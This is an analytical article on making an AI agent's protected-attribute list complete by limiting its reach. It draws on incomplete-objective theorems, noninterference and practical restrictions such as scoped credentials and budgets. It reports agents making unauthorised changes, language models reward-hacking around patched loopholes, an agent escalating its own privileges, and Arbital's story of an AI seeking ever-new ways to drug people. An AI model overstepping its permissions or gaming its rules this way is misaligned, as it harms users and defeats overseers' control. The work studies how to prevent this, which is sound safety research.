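# When limiting what an AI agent can affect makes a finite list of protected attributes complete

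## Why short lists of protected attributes fail, and how limited reach could help

An AI agent is a program, sometimes in charge of a robot body, that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective set by its designers. Objectives refer to attributes, which are features of the world that can take different values, such as a bank balance, the number of open support tickets, or whether a door is open. People care about far more attributes than anyone writes into an objective. An agent that acts on the objective alone has no reason to preserve the others, and it has a reason to make them worse whenever doing so would advance the objective even slightly.

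Suppose the owner of a laptop tells an agent to free as much disk space as it can. The agent clears the temporary files, as the owner intended, then deletes the photographs because they take up space too. The owner restores the photographs from a backup and adds a rule that the agent must leave them alone. That rule starts a protected list, which contains the attributes that the owner tells, or forces, the agent not to change. On the next run the agent deletes the tax records. The owner can add those too, but each addition protects only against a loss that somebody has already suffered or foreseen, and the laptop holds many other files.

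The owner could also limit what the agent can touch. If the agent may delete files in only one folder, tax records stored elsewhere are safe without being on a list. An agent's reach is the set of attributes that some sequence of its permitted actions can change by more than a stated amount within a stated time. A protected list is complete when it and the objective together cover every attribute within the agent's reach that matters, so the list can be short when the reach is small.

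Agents already make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of eleven language models, from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers recorded which changes the user had authorised and compared them with what the agent did. The agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a typical case, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket. Much of the total comes from requests that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. On the 156 tasks without that ambiguity, the agent made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of successful runs. These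 figures count unauthorised changes whether or not they caused harm, and an extra comment on a ticket is far less harmful than emptying a bank account.

Most of those agents seem to have overstepped by guessing or trying to be helpful, whereas the theoretical worry is about an agent that gains something by overstepping.

### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimising an incomplete objective does harm. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Utility, which measures how good a state is for people, is a continuous function of these numbers and rises whenever any of them rises. The world cannot supply everything at once, so a state is feasible only if a constraint function is at or below zero. The constraint function is also continuous and rises with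 every attribute; one can think of it as the amount of some shared resource in use minus the amount that exists. Each attribute i also has a lower bound b_i.

The agent receives an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The objective is continuous and increases with each of these J attributes. The agent moves the world from its starting state along a continuous path of feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume complete optimisation, meaning that in the long run the objective approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. They place no other restriction on the path, and the agent can affect all L attributes.

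The paper's example is a recommender system, a program that decides which posts or videos a user sees. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents the user's finite attention and the space on the screen. When the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises, levels off and then falls. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss of utility.

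Theorem 1 of the paper explains the drop. If the agent optimises an incomplete objective of this kind and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

1. Suppose the opposite, that in the final state some omitted attribute k stands above its lower bound.
2. Lower k by a small amount. The constraint function rises with every attribute, so it falls when k falls, and some of the shared resource comes free.
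3. Spend the freed resource on an attribute j that the objective mentions. Because the constraint function is continuous, a small enough increase in j keeps the state feasible.
4. The objective does not depend on k and it rises with j, so the new state scores higher than the supposed final state. An agent that optimises completely would not have settled there, and k must have been at its lower bound after all.

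The proof assumes that the agent can lower attribute k slightly to raise attribute j slightly. It does not apply if lowering k frees nothing the agent can use, or if the agent has no means of lowering k. A protected list prevents this exchange only for the attributes it holds fixed, so the proof still applies to any attribute that is neither in the objective nor on the list.

An attribute can fall to its lower bound without disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". The lower bound may be a comfortable one, or people may care little about the attribute compared with what the agent gained by reducing it. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a big enough move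 in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Then for any u, any incomplete objective and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound lies below it, optimisation brings utility down to u or lower, however the agent optimises. Conversely, where compactness fails, there is some incomplete objective that an agent can pursue for ever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

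Compactness can hold under ordinary conditions. For example, it holds if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the resource, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Most people value money, leisure or screen time in roughly this way.

The size of the damage therefore depends on how far the agent can lower an omitted attribute. An attribute that the agent cannot lower at all has, in effect, a lower bound equal to its present value. Theorem 1 still holds for that attribute, but the result is harmless because the attribute ends at the value it started with.

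### Four attributes and a total of twenty

A small example shows how much a list of attributes can help. Let utility be √A + √B + √C + √D, so that more of any attribute raises utility, but each further unit adds less than the one before. No attribute can be negative, and their total cannot exceed 20. At the start, A is 1 and the other three are 5 each, which gives a utility of 7.71. The objective mentions only A, which looks reasonable because A is the scarcest attribute and one more unit of it would add the most to utility.

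| Protected list | Can the agent affect D? | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | (20, 0, 0, 0) | 4.47 |
| B | yes | (15, 5, 0, 0) | 6.11 |
| B and C | yes | (10, 5, 5, 0) | 7.63 |
| B and C | no | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 8.94 |

With no list, the agent turns everything into A, and utility ends more than 40% below its starting level. Protecting B reduces the loss and adding C reduces it further, but even with two of the three endangered attributes protected, utility ends slightly lower than if the agent had never been switched on. In the last row, the list is still B and C, but the agent cannot affect D. It can now make more A only from the four units that were unused at the start. Everything else stays fixed, so a gain in the objective is a gain in utility, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove for their model in general.

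The owner in the last row does not need to know that D exists. The list {B, C} would still be long enough if people cared about a thousand further attributes, provided that all of them were out of reach in the same way. But limited reach is not enough on its own. If D is out of reach and the list is empty, the agent drains B and C and utility ends at 6.11. The arrangement also does not guarantee the best result. Utility reaches 8.94, the highest a total of 20 allows, only because of the numbers chosen for this example. From a start of (1, 9, 3, 3), the same arrangement would raise utility from 7.46 to 8.70, which is below the maximum.

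If the agent uses the spare units first, utility rises to 8.94 in every row of the table before the agent takes anything from B, C or D, so a trial that ended there would find nothing wrong with an empty list. With B and C protected, utility drops below its starting value only after D has fallen to about 0.006. If D had a lower bound of 1 instead of 0, the agent would push it down to 1 and utility would finish at 8.47, a clear gain. Theorem 1 holds with either bound, but the bound determines whether utility ends in a loss or a gain, which is why Theorem 2 needs a condition on it.

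A longer list can even make things worse. Suppose the objective is changed so that the agent must bring A to 10 and then stop. After using the spare units, it still needs five more, and suppose it takes them evenly from the attributes it is free to lower. With no list, the loss is split among B, C and D, and utility ends at 8.64. If B is protected, the loss is split between C and D, and utility ends at 8.56. If B and C are both protected, the whole loss falls on D, and utility ends at 7.63. Each attribute matters more the less there is of it, so losing the same five units lowers utility most when they all come from one attribute.

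An agent that has some concern for what its objective omits can still give it too little effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an agent that divides a finite budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, of which an evaluation covers only a few. The agent weights each dimension by a mixture of the evaluation's weight and its designers' true weight, so a dimension that the evaluation misses gets only the designers' part. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the designers would, and in ordinary cases puts in less. They trace the idea to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift their effort to the tasks that are easy to measure.

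Suppose an agent divides an effort budget of 20 among the same four attributes. The evaluation covers only A, and the agent weighs the evaluation and the designers' wishes equally. It then gives A about 11.4 units and each of the others about 2.9, whereas the designers would have given 5 to each. Utility is 8.45 out of a possible 8.94. Partial agreement with the designers therefore prevents the collapse to zero that Theorem 1 describes, but the agent still favors A and some utility is lost. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the agent's objective matches the designers' wishes, which nobody knows how to measure well in a real agent.

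### Blocking one route at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why continuing to add to the list may not solve the problem. If an agent finds that X is its best option, and its designers add a penalty that they believe covers X, the next-best option is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

The article illustrates this with a story in which each patch handles the options an AI has found so far, but the next increase in capability lets it find new ones. Programmers give the AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it finds the option of giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every drug on the official schedules, it starts planning research into a new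 one. They manage to define a category that covers forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to give the drugs, and after further patches it plans to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. The last patch seems to work until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

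A list of protected attributes is stronger than most of the patches in the story, which forbid actions, because it rules out a change however the agent causes it. If the list includes the amount of any drug in a person's body, it rules out heroin, cocaine, the machine and the hired helpers. The final plan is still allowed, because the amount of opiates a brain makes for itself is a different attribute that nobody had listed.

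Experiments with language models show something like this pattern on a small scale. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to score well under simulated regulations, many of them copied from real rules with the historical amendments removed. Whenever the model found a loophole, a patch generator driven by a language model added a rule against it to a list of patches, and any later plan that broke a patch earned nothing. In five of these environments, run for 100 rounds, the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later plans often used the old mechanism, adjusted to fit the wording of the patches. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also found that in short training runs, blocking the winning loophole delayed exploitation by 10 to 20 steps and moved it to another pattern.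 Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when easier ways to cheat are blocked.

In these training experiments, the problem is in the reward, and the patches were written rules. Some were poor rules that addressed the visible score without changing the mechanism. The experiments do not prove that every list fails, and the Arbital article does not claim that either. Its argument applies only where all three of its preconditions hold.

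One reason short lists fail is that the agent is searching for whatever meets some criterion, so when it is blocked from X, it can find a substitute that meets the same criterion. A stronger search is more likely to find one. When Liu and colleagues showed the same model the growing list of patches without training it further, it rediscovered 43% of the historical loopholes, compared with 61% with training.

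Another is that the designers cannot state exactly what they value in the domain. Chess has too many positions for anyone to check them all, yet nobody has to patch a chess program against bad ways of winning, because the rules define which final positions are wins. Few jobs outside games have such a rule. If the laptop's owner could write down exactly what a good state of the disk was, that would be the objective, and the designers would not need a list.

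The remaining precondition is that the domain is rich, so that the neighbours of X are too many and too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described them all. Arbital gives tic-tac-toe as the exception. If a player has an aversion to the centre square, one can check all nine squares to see whether another offers the same advantage while escaping the definition of "centre". None does, because the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each side square on two. A ban on the centre square is therefore complete.

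Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the article criticises a design nobody sensible should build. He thought a system that maximises something explicit, minus a set of ad hoc exclusions, looked doomed for many reasons, and he expected most reasonable people to work on other designs. He and the article's author ended up unsure whether they disagreed, except perhaps about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. The objection applies to a list that someone builds up as failures appear, but it has less force against a list checked against everything the agent can change, because its exclusions are no longer ad hoc.

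Tic-tac-toe has a complete list because anyone can count the squares, but it is harder to say whether a small domain is enough in other cases. Besides the historical regulations, Liu and colleagues built 20 artificial ones, each around a loophole of a type chosen in advance. Training found the planted loopholes early and rediscovered few more after that, as one would hope in a small domain. But about a third of the distinct strategies it produced matched none of the planted loopholes. Some of that third may be worthless, since a language model did the matching and judged many of the strategies not very feasible. Even so, the people who planted the loopholes did not have a complete list of the loopholes in their own regulations.

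A protected list has to cover only the part of the world that the agent's actions can change. The whole world, unlike a tic-tac-toe board, is too large to go through item by item, but that part may be small enough. This leaves open when a real agent's reach is that limited.

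## What it means for a list to be complete given what the agent can affect

Before anyone can judge whether an agent's reach is small enough, they need a condition to check it against. The condition uses four sets of attributes. V contains every attribute that matters to people. O contains those that the objective values correctly, which is stricter than mentioning them, since an objective can mention waiting times and still treat a two-hour wait as no worse than a ten-minute one. P is the protected list. R(T, e) is the agent's reach, counting any change of more than e at any moment within a length of time T, the horizon. An attribute has changed if it differs from the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing. The list is complete when

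V ∩ R(T, e) ⊆ O ∪ P.

That is, everything in both V and R(T, e) must also be in O or P.

Suppose a clinic has an agent whose objective is to shorten waiting times. The agent can move appointments and send patients a reminder with fixed wording. The protected list contains only the doctors' breaks.

| Attribute | Matters? | Within reach? | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting times | yes | yes | the objective |
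| Doctors' breaks | yes | yes | the protected list |
| Messages each patient receives | yes | yes | nothing |
| Colour of calendar entries | no | yes | needs no cover |
| Medical records | yes | no | needs no cover |

The list is incomplete because the agent could send someone forty reminders in a day, and the list doesn't include the number of messages. Adding that attribute completes it. To check the list, the clinic goes through R rather than V and decides whether each attribute matters. Most people find this far easier than thinking of everything that matters.

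The condition is also easy to dispute, because a critic needs only one attribute that matters, isn't covered, and changes under some permitted sequence of actions. The clinic does not need to know R exactly. If it checks that the condition holds for a larger set that certainly contains R, the condition also holds for R, though the list will have a few unnecessary entries.

### Why gains on the objective become real gains

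With a complete list, a result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Proposition 2 applies. Write the state as two parts, s_O for the attributes in O and s_K for everything else that matters, and let s_K⁰ be the starting values of the second part. Define the objective as the utility people would get if the second part never moved:

Ũ(s_O) = U(s_O, s_K⁰).

If the agent visits only states where s_K = s_K⁰, then U(s) = U(s_O, s_K⁰) = Ũ(s_O). The objective and utility are therefore equal in every state the agent visits, so any change the agent makes to one changes the other by the same amount.

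Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent leaves the second part alone. They admit that this is hard to require of a real agent when the attributes are numerous and unknown. A complete list supplies this assumption, because it includes every attribute in the second part that the agent can reach, and the protection holds those fixed, while the agent cannot move the remaining attributes by more than e.

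If e is zero, the equality is exact. If e is larger, the agent may still be able to lower utility through the unprotected attributes that are out of reach in this sense. With n such attributes, each worth at most c units of utility per unit, the loss is at most n × c × e, so a gain on the objective is certain to be a net gain in utility only if it exceeds that amount.

Completeness also requires the protections to hold. If the agent can edit the protected list, or treats it only as advice, s_K can still change.

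The objective must also value the attributes it covers correctly while the others stay fixed. Suppose the utility is again √A + √B + √C + √D, the objective is 2A + B, and C and D are fixed. From A = B = 5, the agent can move to A = 9 and B = 1 without using more of the shared total. The objective rises from 15 to 19, but the utility from A and B falls from 4.47 to 4. This loss occurs without any change in the omitted attributes, because the objective includes B but undervalues it, so B is in V but not in O.

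Other people can also make the objective wrong by changing the second part. Shorter appointments may be a good trade at a clinic with four doctors but a bad one after two of them leave. The agent did not cause the departures, but its objective was right only for the old staffing. This problem does not arise if utility is a sum of separate terms, because the value of one attribute then never depends on another.

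A system that enforces its limits mechanically still needs these premises. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. The paper proves that such limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, but the parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They must also have written the right contract. For example, the hotel clause depends on a rating recorded by an appointed model, so a bad hotel rated 8 satisfies it.

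### A complete list can lapse without anyone editing it

Adding an action or lengthening the horizon never shrinks the reach. Let A be the set of permitted actions and R_A(T, e) the reach it gives.

1. Take any attribute v in R_A(T, e). By definition, some sequence of actions from A makes v differ by more than e, at some moment t no later than T, from its value had the agent done nothing.
2. Enlarge A to A′. The same sequence uses only actions in A′, and it has the same effect. So v is in R_A′(T, e).
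3. Lengthen T to T′. The moment t is no later than T, so it is no later than T′. So v is in R_A(T′, e).

The proof depends on counting a change at any moment within the horizon. If only the final moment counted, a door that closes by itself after a minute would drop out of the reach once the horizon passed one minute. The proof also assumes that the new action is optional and that the rest of the world stays the same. If a new tool arrives together with a new lock, the lock may well reduce what the agent can do.

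V, O and P can therefore stay the same while R grows to include something they do not cover. If the clinic lets its agent correct spelling in medical records, the agent can now affect those records, and a list that was complete becomes incomplete. R can also grow without any new actions if the time horizon is longer. Tight scheduling can make a doctor miss a break within a day, and can lead the doctor to quit within a year. A list that is complete for a large set of actions and a long horizon is also complete for any subset of those actions and any shorter horizon, so it makes sense to check the largest case one expects to allow.

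An agent's reach can also grow when other people change the system around it. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), a paper on rules about who may influence whom in a computer system, lists many events that change what is permitted, including promotions, delegations and the transfer of capabilities. If the clinic's agent works through the receptionist's login and the receptionist becomes office manager, the agent may gain access to the payroll.

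### What "cannot affect" means

Any claim that an agent cannot affect an attribute rests on a comparison between what happens with the agent's action and what happens without it. A structural causal model makes this comparison precise by computing each variable from its direct causes and a random term that represents everything outside the model. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and computing the other variables as before. The agent cannot affect an attribute if, for every setting of the random terms, intervening on the agent's decision does not change the attribute's value.

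Setting an agent's decision by hand shows whether the decision affects an outcome or only coincides with it. For example, a shop's agent orders umbrellas whenever rain is forecast, so wet streets reliably follow its orders. If someone makes it order umbrellas on a dry day, the streets stay dry, so the orders don't cause the wet streets.

In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the agent's decision can affect an attribute only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the attribute. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to study whether the agent would also gain anything by controlling the attribute. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path runs from the decision, through the attribute, to the agent's utility. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts to win clicks, and the posts change the user's opinions,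 which affect later clicks. Rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions removes the incentive to control the user's opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the definition of an incentive deliberately excludes such side effects. Completeness is more demanding, because the list must cover every attribute that the agent can change, even if the agent gains nothing by changing it.

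Computer security arrived at much the same idea from another direction. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition of noninterference, originally to express the requirement that nothing a user with access to secrets does should show up in what other users see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents it as a comparison of two runs of a machine. Take any sequence α of actions by all users and delete, or purge, those of the user who is supposed to have no influence. Start the machine from the same state s₀ each time. Noninterference requires that, for every α and every action a with which someone else tests the result,

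output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a).

We can apply this to an agent by treating the agent as the user to be purged and the protected attribute as what the other users can see. The agent cannot affect the attribute if deleting the agent's actions from any possible log never changes a reading of the attribute.

Nobody can replay every possible log, but Rushby proves that it is enough to check three conditions on single steps. The conditions rely on first deciding which states look alike to someone reading the attribute. States that look alike must give the same reading, and they must still look alike after the same action is applied to both. An action by the agent must also lead to a state that looks like the one before it. Induction on the length of the log then extends the result from single steps to every possible log.

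The causal and security definitions are equivalent. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove that one user interferes with another exactly when, with the other inputs held at some fixed values, the first user's inputs have a causal effect on what the second user sees. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, no one can soundly establish noninterference only by giving a running system inputs and observing its outputs. A different system could have produced the same outputs and still have responded to an input that the tester did not try. An argument that an agent cannot affect something therefore has to draw on knowledge of how the system is built.

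A few recent designs for language-model agents come near to this standard. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has a machine-checked proof of noninterference for programs that call language models, although the guarantee concerns probabilities and doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves the narrower result that asking an agent for its next action leaves the state of the domain unchanged. Carrying out the action may still change the state, so one still has to work out what each action can affect. *PACE* (2026), which checks and blocks tool calls as they leave the agent, treats noninterference as "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

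### Disturbing and steering

If e is zero, these definitions imply that any agent that can move an object can affect almost the whole physical world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity tugs on the moon. Throwing a 100-gram pebble ten metres up changes the moon's acceleration by less than 10⁻³⁵ metres per second squared, an effect that any sensible value of e excludes.

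A threshold on size does not settle every case, because small disturbances can grow. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is enormous, but they argue that it should count as low impact because many other trivial events could have changed the result. They ask instead which changes one could have predicted beforehand. Arbital similarly argues that the AI in the pebble example has no way to identify an effect on the moon that it could control.

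An agent can disturb an attribute without being able to steer it. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and lies under a cup, and the agent may turn it over without looking. Turning it always changes which face is up, but the chance of heads is one half whether or not the agent turns it. If the agent may look first, it can steer the coin to heads by turning it over only when it shows tails.

An agent steers an attribute when some plan that uses only what the agent can observe shifts the attribute's probabilities by more than a stated amount. For a numerical attribute, one can measure the shift in its average value instead. An agent that steers an attribute must also disturb it, because the average of a set of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. An agent can steer an attribute without fine control. For example, an agent that shuffles medical records at random cannot choose where any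 page ends up, but it predictably makes the records less accurate.

*Mathematical Models of Computer Security* (Ryan, 2001) describes the same gap in encrypted messages. Changing the secret text changes the encrypted text that everyone can see, so noninterference fails. But if the encryption is good, nobody without the key learns anything from the change.

*The piranha problem* (2021), a paper about social science, distinguishes the claim that small changes can have big effects from the much stronger claim that they can have big and predictable effects. It adds that when very many factors are at work, their interactions can drown out the main effect of any one of them. The philosophy paper *Causation Beyond Manipulation* goes further and argues that in chaotic systems, what counts as a cause has no determinate answer. If so, defining reach by predictable change is safer than defining it by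 causation alone.

An agent can still steer a chaotic system, however. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that chaos prevents any intelligence from forecasting the weather far ahead, but that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds. What an agent can steer also depends on what it knows. In the coin example, permission to look under the cup gives the agent no new way to move the coin, but lets it control the coin where before it could only disturb it. A tool that only reads data can therefore extend an agent's reach in this sense, and someone who counts only tools that write will miss it.

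For files, accounts and databases, disturbing is usually the better test because a permission can block every change, so e can be zero and nobody has to guess how well the agent predicts. For the physical world and for crowds of people, steering is the only usable test. Under that test, Proposition 2 holds on average if utility is the sum of one part that depends on the attributes in O and another that depends on the rest, and if the agent leaves the joint probabilities of the rest unchanged.

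### Hard cases

Suppose the clinic has two sites and the agent moves patients between them to save the doctors time. Each of 1,000 patients now travels 0.01 hours (36 seconds) longer, so together they lose ten hours. With e set at 0.02 hours, no patient's travel time is within reach, and the list can be complete without mentioning travel. If the doctors gain three hours and everyone's time counts equally, the net loss is seven hours. The earlier bound allows for this, since 1,000 attributes that can each move by up to 0.02 hours can together lose up to 20 hours.

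Proposals to penalise an AI for its overall impact have to make a similar choice. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) defines one such measure as the expected size of the largest single shift, which would be 0.01 here. Another measure it reviews adds up many shifts, which would give 10. The simplest repair is to treat total travel time as an attribute of its own, though the clinic could instead set e much lower. Total travel time moves by ten hours, so it is within the agent's reach and the list needs to cover it.

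Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Moving a patient's appointment is harmless if the clinic sends a message about it, and sending no message is harmless if the appointment has not moved. But if the agent moves the appointment and sends no message, the patient turns up on the wrong day. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same structure in a scheme for deflecting an asteroid with a laser. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, each acting as though the other were switched off. Neither coordinate is useful alone, so each AI counts as having a low impact, but together they aim the laser.

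The completeness condition still holds in this case if V is drawn up properly. V may omit an attribute only if it makes no difference to utility, whatever values the other attributes could take. Anyone who judges attributes one at a time, with everything else as it is today, will leave out too many. Sometimes it is easier to add a combination to V as a single attribute, such as "moved without notice", although 100 attributes already make 4,950 pairs. Similarly, if two hidden coins are known to match and the agent turns one over, each still has an even chance of being heads, but they no longer match.

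The attributes may be too coarse. If the protected attribute is that each doctor has two breaks, the agent can shorten both to a minute without changing it. A set of attributes is fine enough only if any two states with the same attribute values are equally good for people. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) makes a related assumption. It replaces the full transcript of an agent's work with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has made an irreversible call, and assumes that these facts are enough to determine how the system could behave next. If two transcripts match on these facts but lead to different dangers, the safety certificate will be the same for both.

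To avoid coarseness, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that a powerful AI could not do much without disturbing some of them. The list for an agent that can affect only a little needs far fewer attributes, but they have to be the right ones. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against measuring importance by large physical objects. An AI that slightly unbalanced the Earth would displace so much mass among the planets over a billion years that killing every human would look trivial by that measure.

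Harm can also occur because people stop doing something. Suppose the clinic's receptionist used to phone frail patients who missed an appointment, but stops once the agent starts sending reminders. The agent never acts on those calls. They stop whether the agent is working or installed but idle, so comparing those two cases makes the calls appear to be outside what the agent can affect. The purge test also misses this effect, because it removes the agent's actions but leaves everyone else's unchanged.

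The remedy is to compare with a world in which the clinic never installed the agent, and to include the staff in the system under study. Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which the AI was never switched on, but they also propose keeping the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. That removes the effects of people knowing about the AI, whereas a clinic's staff will know about the agent. Tschantz and colleagues faced a related problem when they studied how Google uses personal data. Google alone might pass their test while Google and its advertisers together fail it, because information can travel out to an advertiser and back.

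Once people rely on the agent, doing nothing becomes harmful too. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car in a bend, which crashes if the agent stops acting. If the car's impact were measured against inaction from that moment on, the car would get credit for preventing a crash that was possible only because it was there. They also find faults in the alternatives. If the agent treats any departure from the starting state as its own impact, it has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it compares with a world where it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own earlier effects long after others have made plans that depend on them. These faults matter less here, because the clinic uses the comparison to draw up a list and does not reward the agent for matching it.

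When many copies of an agent run at once, the reach to calculate is that of the whole fleet, treated as a single agent whose permitted actions are those of all the copies. For example, a clinic's agent that is short of slots may suggest that a patient try the local hospital. One clinic sends an extra patient only every few weeks, but a hundred clinics may fill the emergency department. By the proof above, the fleet's reach contains the reach of each copy, because the other copies could all take no action. It may also contain attributes that no copy could move far enough alone. The definition also covers an agent that starts its own helpers, because whatever the helpers change is a consequence of starting them.

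Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the risk that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, and describe this as a patch for one problem. Guarantees that hold for separate systems may also fail when the systems are combined. Ryan reports that this happened with an early extension of noninterference to systems with some randomness in their behaviour, where two systems could each satisfy the property but violate it when joined. Similarly, a hundred clinics with different owners could each have a list that is complete for its own agent, without anyone having checked whether a list is complete for all the agents together.

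## Ways to restrict what an agent can affect

A designer whose protected list is incomplete can add to the list or restrict what the agent can affect until the existing list covers it. Restricting the agent starts with its affordances, which *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that an AI system's environment makes available to it. Examples include a mail account, a payment card and a robot's gripper.

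Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, advise decision-makers to restrict three things: where and for what they use an AI system, its affordances (such as accounts or access to a site), and its permissions (the actions it is authorized to take). They chose these because researchers do not yet agree on which abilities or tendencies would make a system dangerous, or at what level, whereas anyone can check which accounts a system has. For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the task needs it and considering every action it would make possible. Permissions can still limit how the system uses an affordance that the task needs. For example, an agent that monitors a social media site needs access to the site, but it can be allowed to read posts and not to publish them.

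Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can affect only if something outside the agent enforces the restriction. If a website would accept a post from the agent's account and only the agent's instructions forbid posting, publishing should still count as one of the agent's possible actions.

### Tools, parameters and credentials

Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The employee who used to do this had access to the shop's email account, payment account and order database. If the agent gets the same access, it can empty the payment account, email anything to anyone and change any order.

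The shop could instead build three narrow tools. One looks up an order by its number, one refunds an order, and one sends a message to the customer who placed it. The agent can then no longer change supplier payments, prices, or anything else that required the old accounts. It can still choose the size of the refund and the wording of the message. One drawback is that it can no longer help a customer who has lost the order number.

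Removing a tool protects an attribute only if the agent has no other tool that can change it. For example, removing the tool that deletes customer accounts achieves little if the agent can still overwrite every field of an account with blanks. A command line or a web browser can replace many missing tools.

Limits on parameters let the agent keep a tool but restrict how it can use it. The shop might cap each refund at £50 and let the agent choose only among 20 fixed messages. The agent then cannot insult a customer or promise a free holiday. However, it can still send "Your refund is on its way" to someone whose refund it has refused, and repeat the message every hour. Customers with larger claims or unusual questions have to wait for the staff.

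A scoped credential is a login with limited rights, which the service itself enforces. If the agent's login can read orders but not change them, no tool can change an order through that login, including tools added later. This makes a credential more robust than a ban on particular tools. However, it can only be as precise as the service allows. If the payment company offers only "view only" and "full access", an agent that issues refunds needs full access. An agent can also use some rights to gain others. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that could escalate its own privileges because it can create cloud accounts and manage credentials.

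### Budgets of money, time and steps

The £50 cap does not limit the number of refunds, so a thousand £50 refunds would cost the shop £50,000. Adding a monthly budget limits the total to, say, £2,000 a month. If the shop can tolerate that loss, it can set the threshold e for its bank balance at £2,000, which puts the balance outside the agent's reach. However, legitimate refunds also use up the budget. If 200 customers return a faulty £30 kettle in one month, the agent can refund only 66 of them.

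When agents share a budget, the spending limit has to apply to their combined spending. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes two agents that share $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each has access only to its own part of the accounts, so both can spend their full amounts at the same time and exceed the budget by $5,000. The paper's remedy is a central program that has access to the total and decides on one proposal at a time.

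A limit on the number of steps prevents an agent from affecting any attribute that takes more steps to change. A limit on working time rules out changes that require a slow sequence of actions, but it does not shorten the horizon. If the horizon is a month and the agent may work for an hour, customers still have a month to forward a message it sends in the last second. Both limits also rule out long tasks, even if every step is harmless.

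### Working on a copy

The agent can work on a copy of the files or records, and a person later applies its changes to the original. Until then, the agent cannot change the original. Comparing the copy with the original shows every field the agent changed, so nobody has to predict which fields it might change. However, the comparison covers only what the copy contains, and the agent may also influence the person who reads its proposed changes.

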